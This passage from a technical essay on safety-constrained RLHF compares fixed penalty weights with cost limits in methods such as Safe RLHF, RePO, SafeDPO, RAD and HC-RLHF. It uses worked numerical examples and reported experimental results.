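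Dai and colleagues then trained a model with PPO on the overall preferences. It became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF also had the safe/unsafe labels, a second scoring model and a multiplier that changed during training, so the comparison changes several things at once.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, repeated the comparison on a larger dataset with three starting models, all from the Llama family. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against its starting model:

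| Starting model | Helpfulness, one label | Helpfulness, two labels | Harmlessness, one label | Harmlessness, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 92.5 |

Two labels did better than one on all three models, but the gain in harmlessness on Alpaca1 was only 0.4 points. This is surprising because Alpaca1 is the closest of the three to the model that Dai and colleagues used. Annotators may have given safety more weight in this dataset's overall judgements because those judgements built on safety labels the team had already assigned. The algorithms also differed again, with ordinary RLHF used for one label and Safe RLHF for two.

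The choice of dataset mattered more than the number of labels. When Ji and colleagues ran Safe RLHF on BeaverTails, an older dataset with two labels, the harmlessness win rates were 83.7%, 63.8% and 77.1%, all lower than those with one label on the new dataset.

### What a model can learn from overall judgements

If every annotator judges responses by r − w·c, with the same w for every prompt, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices will recover r − w·c, apart from a constant for each prompt. RLHF on this score is then the fixed-weight problem. If annotators tolerate more harm on some topics than on others, or differ from one another, the learned score won't have this form.

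The three-response example shows how far off it can be. Suppose half the annotators ignore harm (w = 0) and half care about it a lot (w = 4). The first group usually prefers the full answer to the cautious one, and the second almost never does, so the full answer beats the cautious one 37% of the time overall. The full answer beats the refusal 44% of the time, and the cautious answer and the refusal each beat the other half the time.

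No set of three scores reproduces these percentages exactly. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best fit puts the full answer 0.43 and the refusal 0.10 below the cautious answer. Matching the first gap with r − w·c requires a w of about 0.96, and matching the second requires about 1.8, while the annotators' average weight is 2.

Even if every annotator used the same w, the developer couldn't change it later. A model of r − w·c alone can't separate the effects of harm and unhelpfulness on a low score, so the developer can't measure average cost or work out the weight for a different limit. With separate scores, changing the limit only requires another search over stored samples.

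### Where zero comes from

Adding the same amount to the cost of every response to a prompt doesn't change how the responses compare, so comparisons can't set the zero point that a limit on average cost needs.

The three responses in the earlier example have costs of 1, −0.5 and −1, and the limit is zero. If a cost model adds 2 to each cost, they become 3, 1.5 and 1, and no policy can meet the limit. If it subtracts 2, they become −1, −2.5 and −3, every policy meets the limit, and λ* is zero. All three sets of costs fit the comparisons equally well.

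Treating the preferred response as safe doesn't help, because the safer of two responses may still be harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred responses in one version of the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset to be unsafe. In the first round of Safe RLHF, human labelers marked one response safe and the other unsafe in only about 15% of the pairs. In the rest, both responses were safe or both were unsafe, so knowing which was safer gave no information about where the boundary between safe and unsafe was.

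Dai and colleagues solved this by also training the cost model on the safe/unsafe labels. Write y_h for the more harmful response in a pair and y_s for the safer one, and let s(y) be +1 if annotators marked y as unsafe and −1 if they marked it as safe. The loss for the pair, apart from a regularisation term, is:

−log σ(c(x, y_h) − c(x, y_s)) − log σ(s(y_h)·c(x, y_h)) − log σ(s(y_s)·c(x, y_s)).

The first term is the usual one for comparisons. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary response on the boundary, where the cost is zero. They also make σ(c) the model's rough estimate of the probability that an annotator would mark the response as unsafe. A cost of −3 corresponds to about 5%, and a cost of zero to 50%.

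Without the two added terms, the cost model predicted 69.5% of the preferences but only 55.4% of the safety labels. Safe and unsafe responses had such similar scores that Dai and colleagues could not find a workable threshold. With the added terms, the first-round cost model predicted 74.5% of the preferences and 95.6% of the safety labels, so the labels seem to have helped with ranking too. Accuracy on safety labels fell to about 85% in the next two rounds, perhaps because the researchers added prompts designed to elicit unsafe responses.

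The comparisons also matter, since training improved harmlessness much less when Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost. Training a classifier does little to separate its scores for mildly harmful and very harmful responses if annotators would mark both as unsafe, so those scores give the policy little guidance on how to improve.

Pandit and colleagues object that a model trained on comparisons must give one of two harmless responses a higher cost. That is true, but both costs can still be below zero, at −2 and −4 for example. The objection matters more for the average cost, which falls by two units when a model switches from the first response to the second, even though the second is no safer. Pandit and colleagues also show responses that their labels mark as safe but that Safe RLHF's cost model scores as unsafe, apparently because they contain alarming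 words used innocently. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

On average, a cost of zero seems to be at about the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of responses, counting grades of 3 and below as unsafe, and found that a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4. A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), also fits separate models to separate labels and treats a cost above zero as harmful.

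### Limits stated as an improvement

Huang and colleagues require the policy's average cost to be at least b below the reference policy's, so their limit does not depend on where the cost scale has its zero. In the three-response example, b = 0.15 gives the same problem as d = 0. If the cost model adds 2 to every score, no policy can meet the limit of zero, but requiring a reduction of 0.15 still gives λ* ≈ 1.06.

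However, a limit of this kind guarantees only that the model is less harmful than the reference policy. If the reference is very harmful, the model may still be harmful after a large improvement. The requirement also changes when the reference does. Safe RLHF used the model from each round as the reference for the next, and its limit was −3 in both the second and third rounds. If the cost scale stayed the same, a model that met the limit in round two could meet it in round three without getting any safer. A required improvement of 3 over the reference would have forced a further reduction in cost each round.

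### When the scores change

Since each limit d corresponds to a weight w, the practical difference between them is which one stays fixed when something else changes. Reward models often change. The Bradley–Terry model ties the size of score differences to how consistently people choose, so if cleaner labels raised the share choosing the better response from 73% to 88%, the gap between the two scores would double from 1 to 2. Training settings can also change the scale of the scores. Dai and colleagues penalised large reward scores in their second and third rounds but not in the first, and this penalty would tend to shrink the scale.

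In the table below, the developer in the three-response example starts with β = 1, d = 0 and the exact weight of 1.0645. One thing then changes, and the developer keeps either the old weight or the old limit.

| Change | Average cost with the old weight | New λ* with the old limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.06 |
| Reward scores double | 0.50 | 1.88 |
| Cost scores double | −0.54 (in the original units) | 0.53 |
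| β falls to 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.94 |

Doubling the reward makes the old weight far too low. The model gives the full answer 68% of the time instead of 39%, and average cost rises to 0.50, well over the limit. Doubling the weight as well would make it too high, because doubling both has the same effect as halving β. A developer who has the threshold can recompute λ* as 1.88, which keeps average cost within the limit. The policy still changes somewhat, to probabilities of 0.37, 0.51 and 0.12, because the larger rewards have more influence relative to the KL penalty.

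The threshold is less robust to changes in the cost model. If the model's outputs double, a limit of zero keeps its meaning, but a limit of −3 is only as strict as −1.5 was before. If retraining shifts the cost model's zero point, any absolute limit, including zero, changes meaning.

Huang and colleagues prove a more general result for a developer who uses imperfect reward and cost models to calculate λ* and find the policy. Errors in the reward model reduce the objective in proportion to their size, while the possible shortfall in safety depends on errors in the cost model. The theorem assumes that the estimated problem is strictly feasible and that the true optimum also satisfies the estimated constraint. Only errors in the score differences between responses to the same prompt count, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores has no effect. With a fixed weight, errors in the reward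 model also affect safety, because overestimating the reward for harmful answers directly makes the model more harmful.

### The case for setting a limit

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that deep learning researchers should state non-negotiable requirements as constraints. They point out that a weight's meaning depends on the units of the two quantities it combines, and that a weight that works for one model may fail for another.

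They illustrate the difficulty with a small classification task that required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as learning rates for an adaptive multiplier, 15 of them reached the target. They concede that a finer search would probably have found a suitable weight. The argument is weaker still for RLHF with a KL penalty, because a developer can estimate the weight from samples before training.

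The accountability argument doesn't depend on how hard the weight is to find. If a developer promises an average cost of at most −3, other people can measure it and check whether the developer kept the promise. Relaxing the limit to −2 is a visible change. Lowering w from 2 to 1.5 may relax safety just as much, but it can look like routine tuning, and there is no stated level to check the result against. I think this is the best reason to state a limit, and it applies even if the developer trains with a fixed weight.

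### The case for setting a weight

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be more suitable for "proxy quantities for which no clear threshold is available". A learned cost arguably fits this description. Annotators' labels determine where zero is, but not whether a model should average 0, −3 or −5. Dai and colleagues changed their limit from 0 to −3 after the first round, and in their conference slides they describe d as a hyperparameter for overshooting the constraint. A developer who picks d this way tunes it much as others tune w.

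A limit can also hide how much reward is given up for safety. In the three-response example, tightening d from 0 to −0.8 raises λ* from about 1.06 to 3.8, so the last small reduction in harm requires giving up more than three times as much reward. A developer who sets a weight decides in advance how much reward to trade for each unit of harm avoided. The fixed-weight problem also always has a solution.

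A fixed weight also treats each prompt the same way whatever the other prompts are. In the earlier mixture, every response to a tenth of the prompts has a cost of 5. If the other prompts are copies of the three-response example, meeting a limit of zero raises λ* to 2.18. On those other prompts, refusals rise from 18% to 38% of responses and full answers fall from 39% to 9%, although the prompts are no more dangerous than before. Keeping the old weight would leave the answers to them unchanged but raise the overall average cost to 0.5. Which is better depends on whether the developer cares more about total harm or about treating similar requests consistently.

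A developer can also set both a limit and the highest weight they are willing to use to reach it. Pandit and colleagues' objective does this if the developer treats its coefficient as that maximum, because it penalises only the excess over the limit. With a maximum of 2, the example's limit of zero still gives the constrained optimum, since λ* is 1.06. With a limit of −0.8, the best policy is the one for a weight of 2, whose average cost is −0.50. The developer then knows that the policy missed the limit by 0.30 and can decide whether to raise the maximum weight or accept a looser limit.

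## Safety requirements that one weight cannot express

A model can meet a limit on average cost by being very safe on some prompts and harmful on others. If two equally common prompts have average costs of +2 and −2, the overall average is zero, which meets a limit of zero. Stricter requirements prevent this, but most cannot be expressed as one weight on the cost score.

### How safe answers offset harmful ones

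*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem "safety compensation" and illustrates it with two responses whose costs are −10 and +5.

Training with a limit on average cost can produce this pattern even when the model could do better. Suppose β = 1 and there are two equally common prompts, one dangerous and one ordinary. Each has two responses, which the reference policy gives equally often. On the dangerous prompt, the full answer has reward 3 and cost 3, and the refusal has reward 0 and cost −1. On the ordinary prompt, the answer has reward 1 and cost −1, and the refusal has reward 0 and cost −3.

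| Training | Weight, dangerous prompt | Weight, ordinary prompt | Full answers, dangerous prompt | Answers, ordinary prompt | Average costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 95% | 73% | 2.8 and −1.5 |
| Average limit of 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 75% | 51% | 2.0 and −2.0 |
| Limit of 0 for each prompt | 1.02 | 0 | 25% | 73% | 0 and −1.5 |
| One weight that meets both limits | 1.02 | 1.02 | 25% | 26% | 0 and −2.5 |

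With the average limit, the model refuses the ordinary request about half the time, although answering would be safe. Those refusals lower the average cost, which lets the model keep giving the harmful answer to three quarters of the dangerous requests. This is the constrained optimum, so better training would not remove the problem.

Peng and colleagues observed something similar in a real training run. Their starting model's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost did not make the model safer, but training that penalised each unsafe response led to fewer of them.

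### A limit for each prompt

If every prompt has its own limit on average cost, the problem splits into a separate constrained problem for each prompt. Each has its own multiplier λ(x), and the optimal policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp((r(x, y) − λ(x)·c(x, y))/β).

This requires every prompt to have some response with a cost below the limit d. The weight λ(x) is zero for prompts where RLHF on the reward alone would already meet the limit. For other prompts, it is just large enough to bring the average cost down to d.

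One fixed weight reproduces this policy only if every prompt whose responses differ in cost needs the same multiplier. A developer could satisfy all the limits by using the largest λ(x) everywhere, but the model would then answer the ordinary prompt only 26% of the time (last row of the table). Primal-dual training with a single multiplier has the same problem.

A developer could estimate each λ(x) before training by running MoCAN's search separately for each prompt. This would need good samples for every prompt, since sampling errors would no longer average out across prompts. The network would also have to generalise to prompts without a computed multiplier.

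Even then, safe responses to a prompt can offset harmful responses to the same prompt. In the example, the model gives the harmful answer to the dangerous prompt a quarter of the time and still meets the limit for that prompt.

### A limit on the probability of harm

A developer can stop very safe responses from offsetting harmful ones by counting harmful responses instead of averaging costs. Let h(x, y) be 1 if c(x, y) > 0 and 0 otherwise. The average of h is the probability of a harmful response, so the constraint E[h] ≤ 0.05 limits this probability to 5%.

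This is an average-cost constraint with h as the cost, so the earlier equivalence applies. If the limit is achievable with some slack, a single fixed weight on h reproduces the optimum:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp((r(x, y) − w·h(x, y))/β).

The weight divides the odds of a harmful response by e^(w/β) and doesn't change the odds of the safe responses relative to each other. The table below applies this requirement and several others to the earlier example of a full answer, a cautious answer and a refusal, whose costs are 1, −0.5 and −1.

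| Requirement | Full answer | Cautious answer | Refusal | Quantity to subtract from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 1.06·c |
| At most 5% of responses harmful | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 4.24·h |
| Worst 10% of responses average at most 0 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.19 | A multiple of max(c + 0.5, 0) |
| No harmful responses | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | w·h, as w grows without limit |
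| Costs no worse than the reference policy's at any level | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A step function of c |

A weight of about 2.55 on the original cost c would also reduce full answers to 5%, but it would raise refusals to 44%, compared with 19% for the weight on h, because c is lower for a refusal than for a cautious answer. Whether the extra refusals are a disadvantage depends on whether the cautious answer is safe enough.

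Counting harmful responses penalizes a mildly harmful response as much as a catastrophic one. It can also leave harm concentrated on certain prompts, because the weight divides the odds of harm by the same factor on every prompt. If RLHF on the reward alone produces harmful responses 95% of the time on one prompt and 10% on another, dividing both odds by 20 leaves rates of about 49% and 0.6%.

The cost model of Pandit and colleagues comes close to counting harmful responses. It is a classifier trained on safe/unsafe labels, and its output lies between 0 and 1, rising with the predicted likelihood that a response is harmful. A safe response cannot score below zero, so it can offset a harmful one much less than it can under Safe RLHF's cost model.

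Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, still limits only the average of these scores, and Pandit and colleagues say it enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". For the version without a KL penalty, they prove that if rewards are at most R in absolute value and the penalty coefficient is at least R/ε, average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε.

When rewards can be negative, the coefficient seems to need to be twice as large. Suppose the only policy within the limit has reward −R, and another has reward R but exceeds the limit by 1.5ε. A coefficient of R/ε would subtract only 1.5R from the second policy's reward, so it would score −0.5R and still beat the first. In any case, Pandit and colleagues trained with a moderate coefficient and did not use R to set it, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the models they tested.

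The theorem also concerns the classifier's scores, which can be wrong. Pandit and colleagues generated responses to 1,000 prompts with their trained model, and the classifier rated 898 of the responses safe. Human experts judged 56 of those (about 6%) unsafe.

The trained model nevertheless did well in human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate on harmlessness was 59% against Safe RLHF and 52% against SACPO. The experiment changed both the cost model and the training objective, so it doesn't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

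### A limit on every response

Lowering the permitted probability of harm to zero gives the strictest requirement, that no response may have a cost above zero. The best policy is then ordinary RLHF restricted to safe responses:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) if c(x, y) ≤ 0, and π(y | x) = 0 otherwise.

No finite weight on h gives exactly this policy, but a large weight comes close. In the three-response example, the full answer has a probability of about 2.4% at w = 5 and about 0.02% at w = 10. Raising the weight on c leads to a different policy, because it eventually concentrates all the probability on the refusal, which has the lowest cost.

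In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) derive the restricted policy by setting the reward of unsafe responses to minus infinity. They assume that the reference policy gives safe responses at least some fixed positive total probability for every prompt. They prove that the optimal policies for finite penalties converge to the restricted policy as the penalty grows.

Their training method needs no reward model, cost model or multiplier. It starts from pairs of responses with a helpfulness preference and a safe/unsafe label for each response, and changes them as follows:

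- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the method swaps them, so that the safe response becomes the preferred one.
- If both are unsafe, it discards the pair.

SafeDPO trains with DPO on altered preference data in which a safe response is always preferred to an unsafe one. When a pair contains one of each, the loss therefore keeps falling as the model becomes less likely to give the unsafe response. In effect, SafeDPO puts an unlimited weight on the yes/no safety label.

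SafeDPO also has an optional margin Δ, which strengthens the push away from unsafe responses in mixed pairs. *BSO* (2026), which proposes another way to train for safety from preference pairs, objects that the margin is a heuristic not derived from the objective. Consistent with that objection, Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the optimum unchanged. The optimal gap between a safe and an unsafe response is infinite even without the margin, so the margin can only affect how training approaches the optimum.

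Discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe loses information. If every pair for a prompt is discarded, SafeDPO learns nothing from that prompt and has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. In conference slides, Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safety but add that it comes "at the cost of conservativeness". The formula doesn't predict extra refusals, because the reward still determines the relative odds of safe responses. The extra refusals may come from the network generalising too broadly from pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

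Peng and colleagues instead use Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces c with its positive part, max(c, 0), before averaging. The average is zero only if the model never gives a response with a positive cost. For their two responses with costs of −10 and +5, it is 2.5. Pandit and colleagues average first and then take the positive part, which would give zero for these costs.

For a fixed multiplier λ, the ideal RePO objective is r − λ·max(c, 0). The penalty is larger for severe harm than for mild harm, and zero for all safe responses. As λ grows, the optimal policy approaches the one ordinary RLHF would produce if restricted to safe responses.

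Peng and colleagues argue that the usual duality theory is likely to fail here because the requirement leaves no slack. With the KL penalty and Kim and colleagues' assumption about safe responses, the dual function does approach the correct optimum, but only as λ goes to infinity, so no finite multiplier solves the problem exactly. RePO raises λ whenever a batch contains unsafe responses and never lowers it. Once λ reaches its maximum, it stays there, and RePO trains with a fixed weight.

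The implementation approximates r − λ·max(c, 0) by training on the reward alone for safe responses and on Safe RLHF's combined advantage for unsafe ones. A safe response therefore gets no direct credit for being less harmful than the alternatives.

Peng and colleagues trained two models and measured their safety with both the cost model used in training and GPT-4. The two evaluations used mostly different prompts.

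| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
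| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Safe RLHF's results illustrate safety compensation. Its Alpaca model had an average cost of −12.5, far below zero, yet 9% of its responses had a positive cost. RePO had the largest share of safe responses on both models and was slightly more helpful than the starting models by the reward model's scores.

RePO also reached a lower average cost than Safe RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show that penalising individual responses caused the improvement. A stronger penalty on the ordinary cost might also have increased the share of safe responses. On Alpaca-7B, the comparison used released Safe RLHF and SACPO models that other researchers had trained, which adds further differences. Comparing methods at the same average cost would be a better test.

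For both models, GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe. The different prompts may explain part of the gap between the two measures, but a limit on every response also depends on where the cost model puts zero. Safe RLHF's cost model puts it where annotators are as likely to call a response unsafe as safe, so a policy that never exceeds zero could still give many responses that people would object to. Training on r − w·c provides some protection against this because it rewards lower costs, which makes a model more cautious than a hard limit would.

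### Limits on the worst responses

A developer may care most about rare but severe harm. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 90% level is the average cost of the worst 10% of responses. It can be written as

CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[max(c − η, 0)]/0.1.

For a fixed η, limiting this expression means constraining the average of max(c − η, 0), so a single weight on that quantity gives the best policy. The developer also has to search over η. In the three-response example, the best η is −0.5. A CVaR limit of zero reduces the probability of the full answer to about 3% and leaves the cautious answer about four times as likely as the refusal.

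*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) finds the same structure for diffusion models. It penalises a mixture of average cost and CVaR instead of setting a limit. For each η, the optimal policy has the usual form with an adjusted cost, which leaves only a one-dimensional search over η.

### A limit on the whole cost distribution

A broader requirement is first-order stochastic dominance over the reference policy's costs. For every cost level t, the trained model must exceed t no more often than the reference policy does. With finitely many cost levels, this is a list of probability limits, each with its own multiplier. Adding the penalties together gives

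π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp((r(x, y) − G(c(x, y)))/β),

where G is a step function that never decreases as cost rises. A fixed weight on c reproduces the policy only if G happens to match a straight line at the costs that occur.

The requirement can be so restrictive that the optimum is the reference policy itself, as in the three-response example. There, the trained model cannot give the full answer more than 50% of the time, and it must refuse at least 20% of the time, because replacing refusals with cautious answers would raise cost at one level. The steps in G have to cancel the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 exactly, which no weight on c can do.

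*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method called RAD on dominance. RAD compares the model's cost quantiles with the reference policy's, median with median, 90th percentile with 90th percentile, and so on. It adds up the improvements and requires the total to be at least κ. Different versions of RAD give some quantiles more weight than others.

RAD's total leaves out quantiles that get worse. Suppose the reference policy always has a cost of 0, and the trained model has a cost of −20 for 60% of its responses and +5 for the rest. The total improvement is 12, so the model passes with κ = 10, although 40% of its responses have become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure "does not by itself certify" dominance, but they expect the worsened quantiles to disappear as training proceeds.

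When all quantiles have equal weight, RAD's constraint is weaker than requiring average cost to fall by κ. The fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, so any policy that lowers average cost by κ has improvements of at least κ and satisfies the constraint. RAD's constraint alone therefore doesn't prevent safety compensation.

The updates may still encourage a safer distribution. RAD adds a bonus to a response's reward for each of the model's cost quantiles that the response's cost does not exceed. The bonus is a step function of cost, as in the formula for true dominance, but RAD recalculates the steps as the model changes.

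Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B using RAD with seven choices of quantile weights and three random seeds for each. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a cost limit of −10, since the reference policy's average cost was about zero. The learned cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. Five RAD versions scored higher, up to 97% for the CVaR version, but the equal-weight version scored 92% and a version aimed at a single quantile scored 88%.

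The CVaR version had a much lower cost than Safe RLHF among the worst 10% of responses, even though its average cost over all responses was higher. This is good evidence that controlling the worst responses differs in practice from controlling the average, at least on the cost model's own scores.

As a check on the learned cost, GPT-4o-mini compared responses to prompts from HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. The equal-weight version won 38% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 40%. One version that put more weight on high costs won 30%, lost 21% and tied the rest. For several versions, the difference was small compared with the variation between seeds. RAD also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from Safe RLHF, which could explain some of the results.

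### Confidence that the average meets the limit

A developer who limits average cost can measure it only on a finite sample, so a model may appear to meet the limit by luck. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, addresses this uncertainty. It divides the prompts into a training set and a test set, then works in two steps:

1. It trains the model under the constraint μ + K·S ≤ d, where μ is the average cost, S is the standard deviation of cost, and K depends on the sample sizes and the required confidence.
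2. It measures costs on the test set and calculates an upper confidence bound for the average. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns no model.

The extra K·S in training makes the model more likely to pass the test. It also changes the form of the optimum. When costs vary and the limit binds, the solution should satisfy

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp((r − λ·[c + K·(c − μ)²/(2S)])/β),

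where μ and S are the policy's own average and standard deviation. A fixed weight on c doesn't reproduce this unless K is negligible or the responses have too few different costs to reveal the curve. The squared term penalises unusual costs in both directions. Once a response's cost is more than S/K below the average, making it safer still increases the penalty.

The usual proof of strong duality doesn't cover this constraint either, because a mixture of two policies that satisfy the constraint can violate it. With K = 2 and a limit of zero, a policy whose cost is always −3 and one whose cost is always −0.5 both pass. An equal mixture of them has a mean cost of −1.75 and a standard deviation of 1.25, so its mean plus two standard deviations is 0.75, which is over the limit.

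The method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 90%, that it won't return a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This assumes that the average is approximately normally distributed and that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test set. If people find new jailbreaks after deployment, the guarantee may no longer hold. The guarantee also permits safety compensation, where safer responses to some prompts offset unsafe responses to others, because it covers only the average.

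In 30 runs with a required confidence of 90%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs would be only about 4%. That is reasonable evidence for the guarantee, but every trained model passed the test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject a bad one. In a separate experiment with one run for each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

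These results all concern the learned cost. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, so the zero of its scale is arbitrary. Researchers can be confident that the average cost is below zero without knowing how many responses people would consider harmful.
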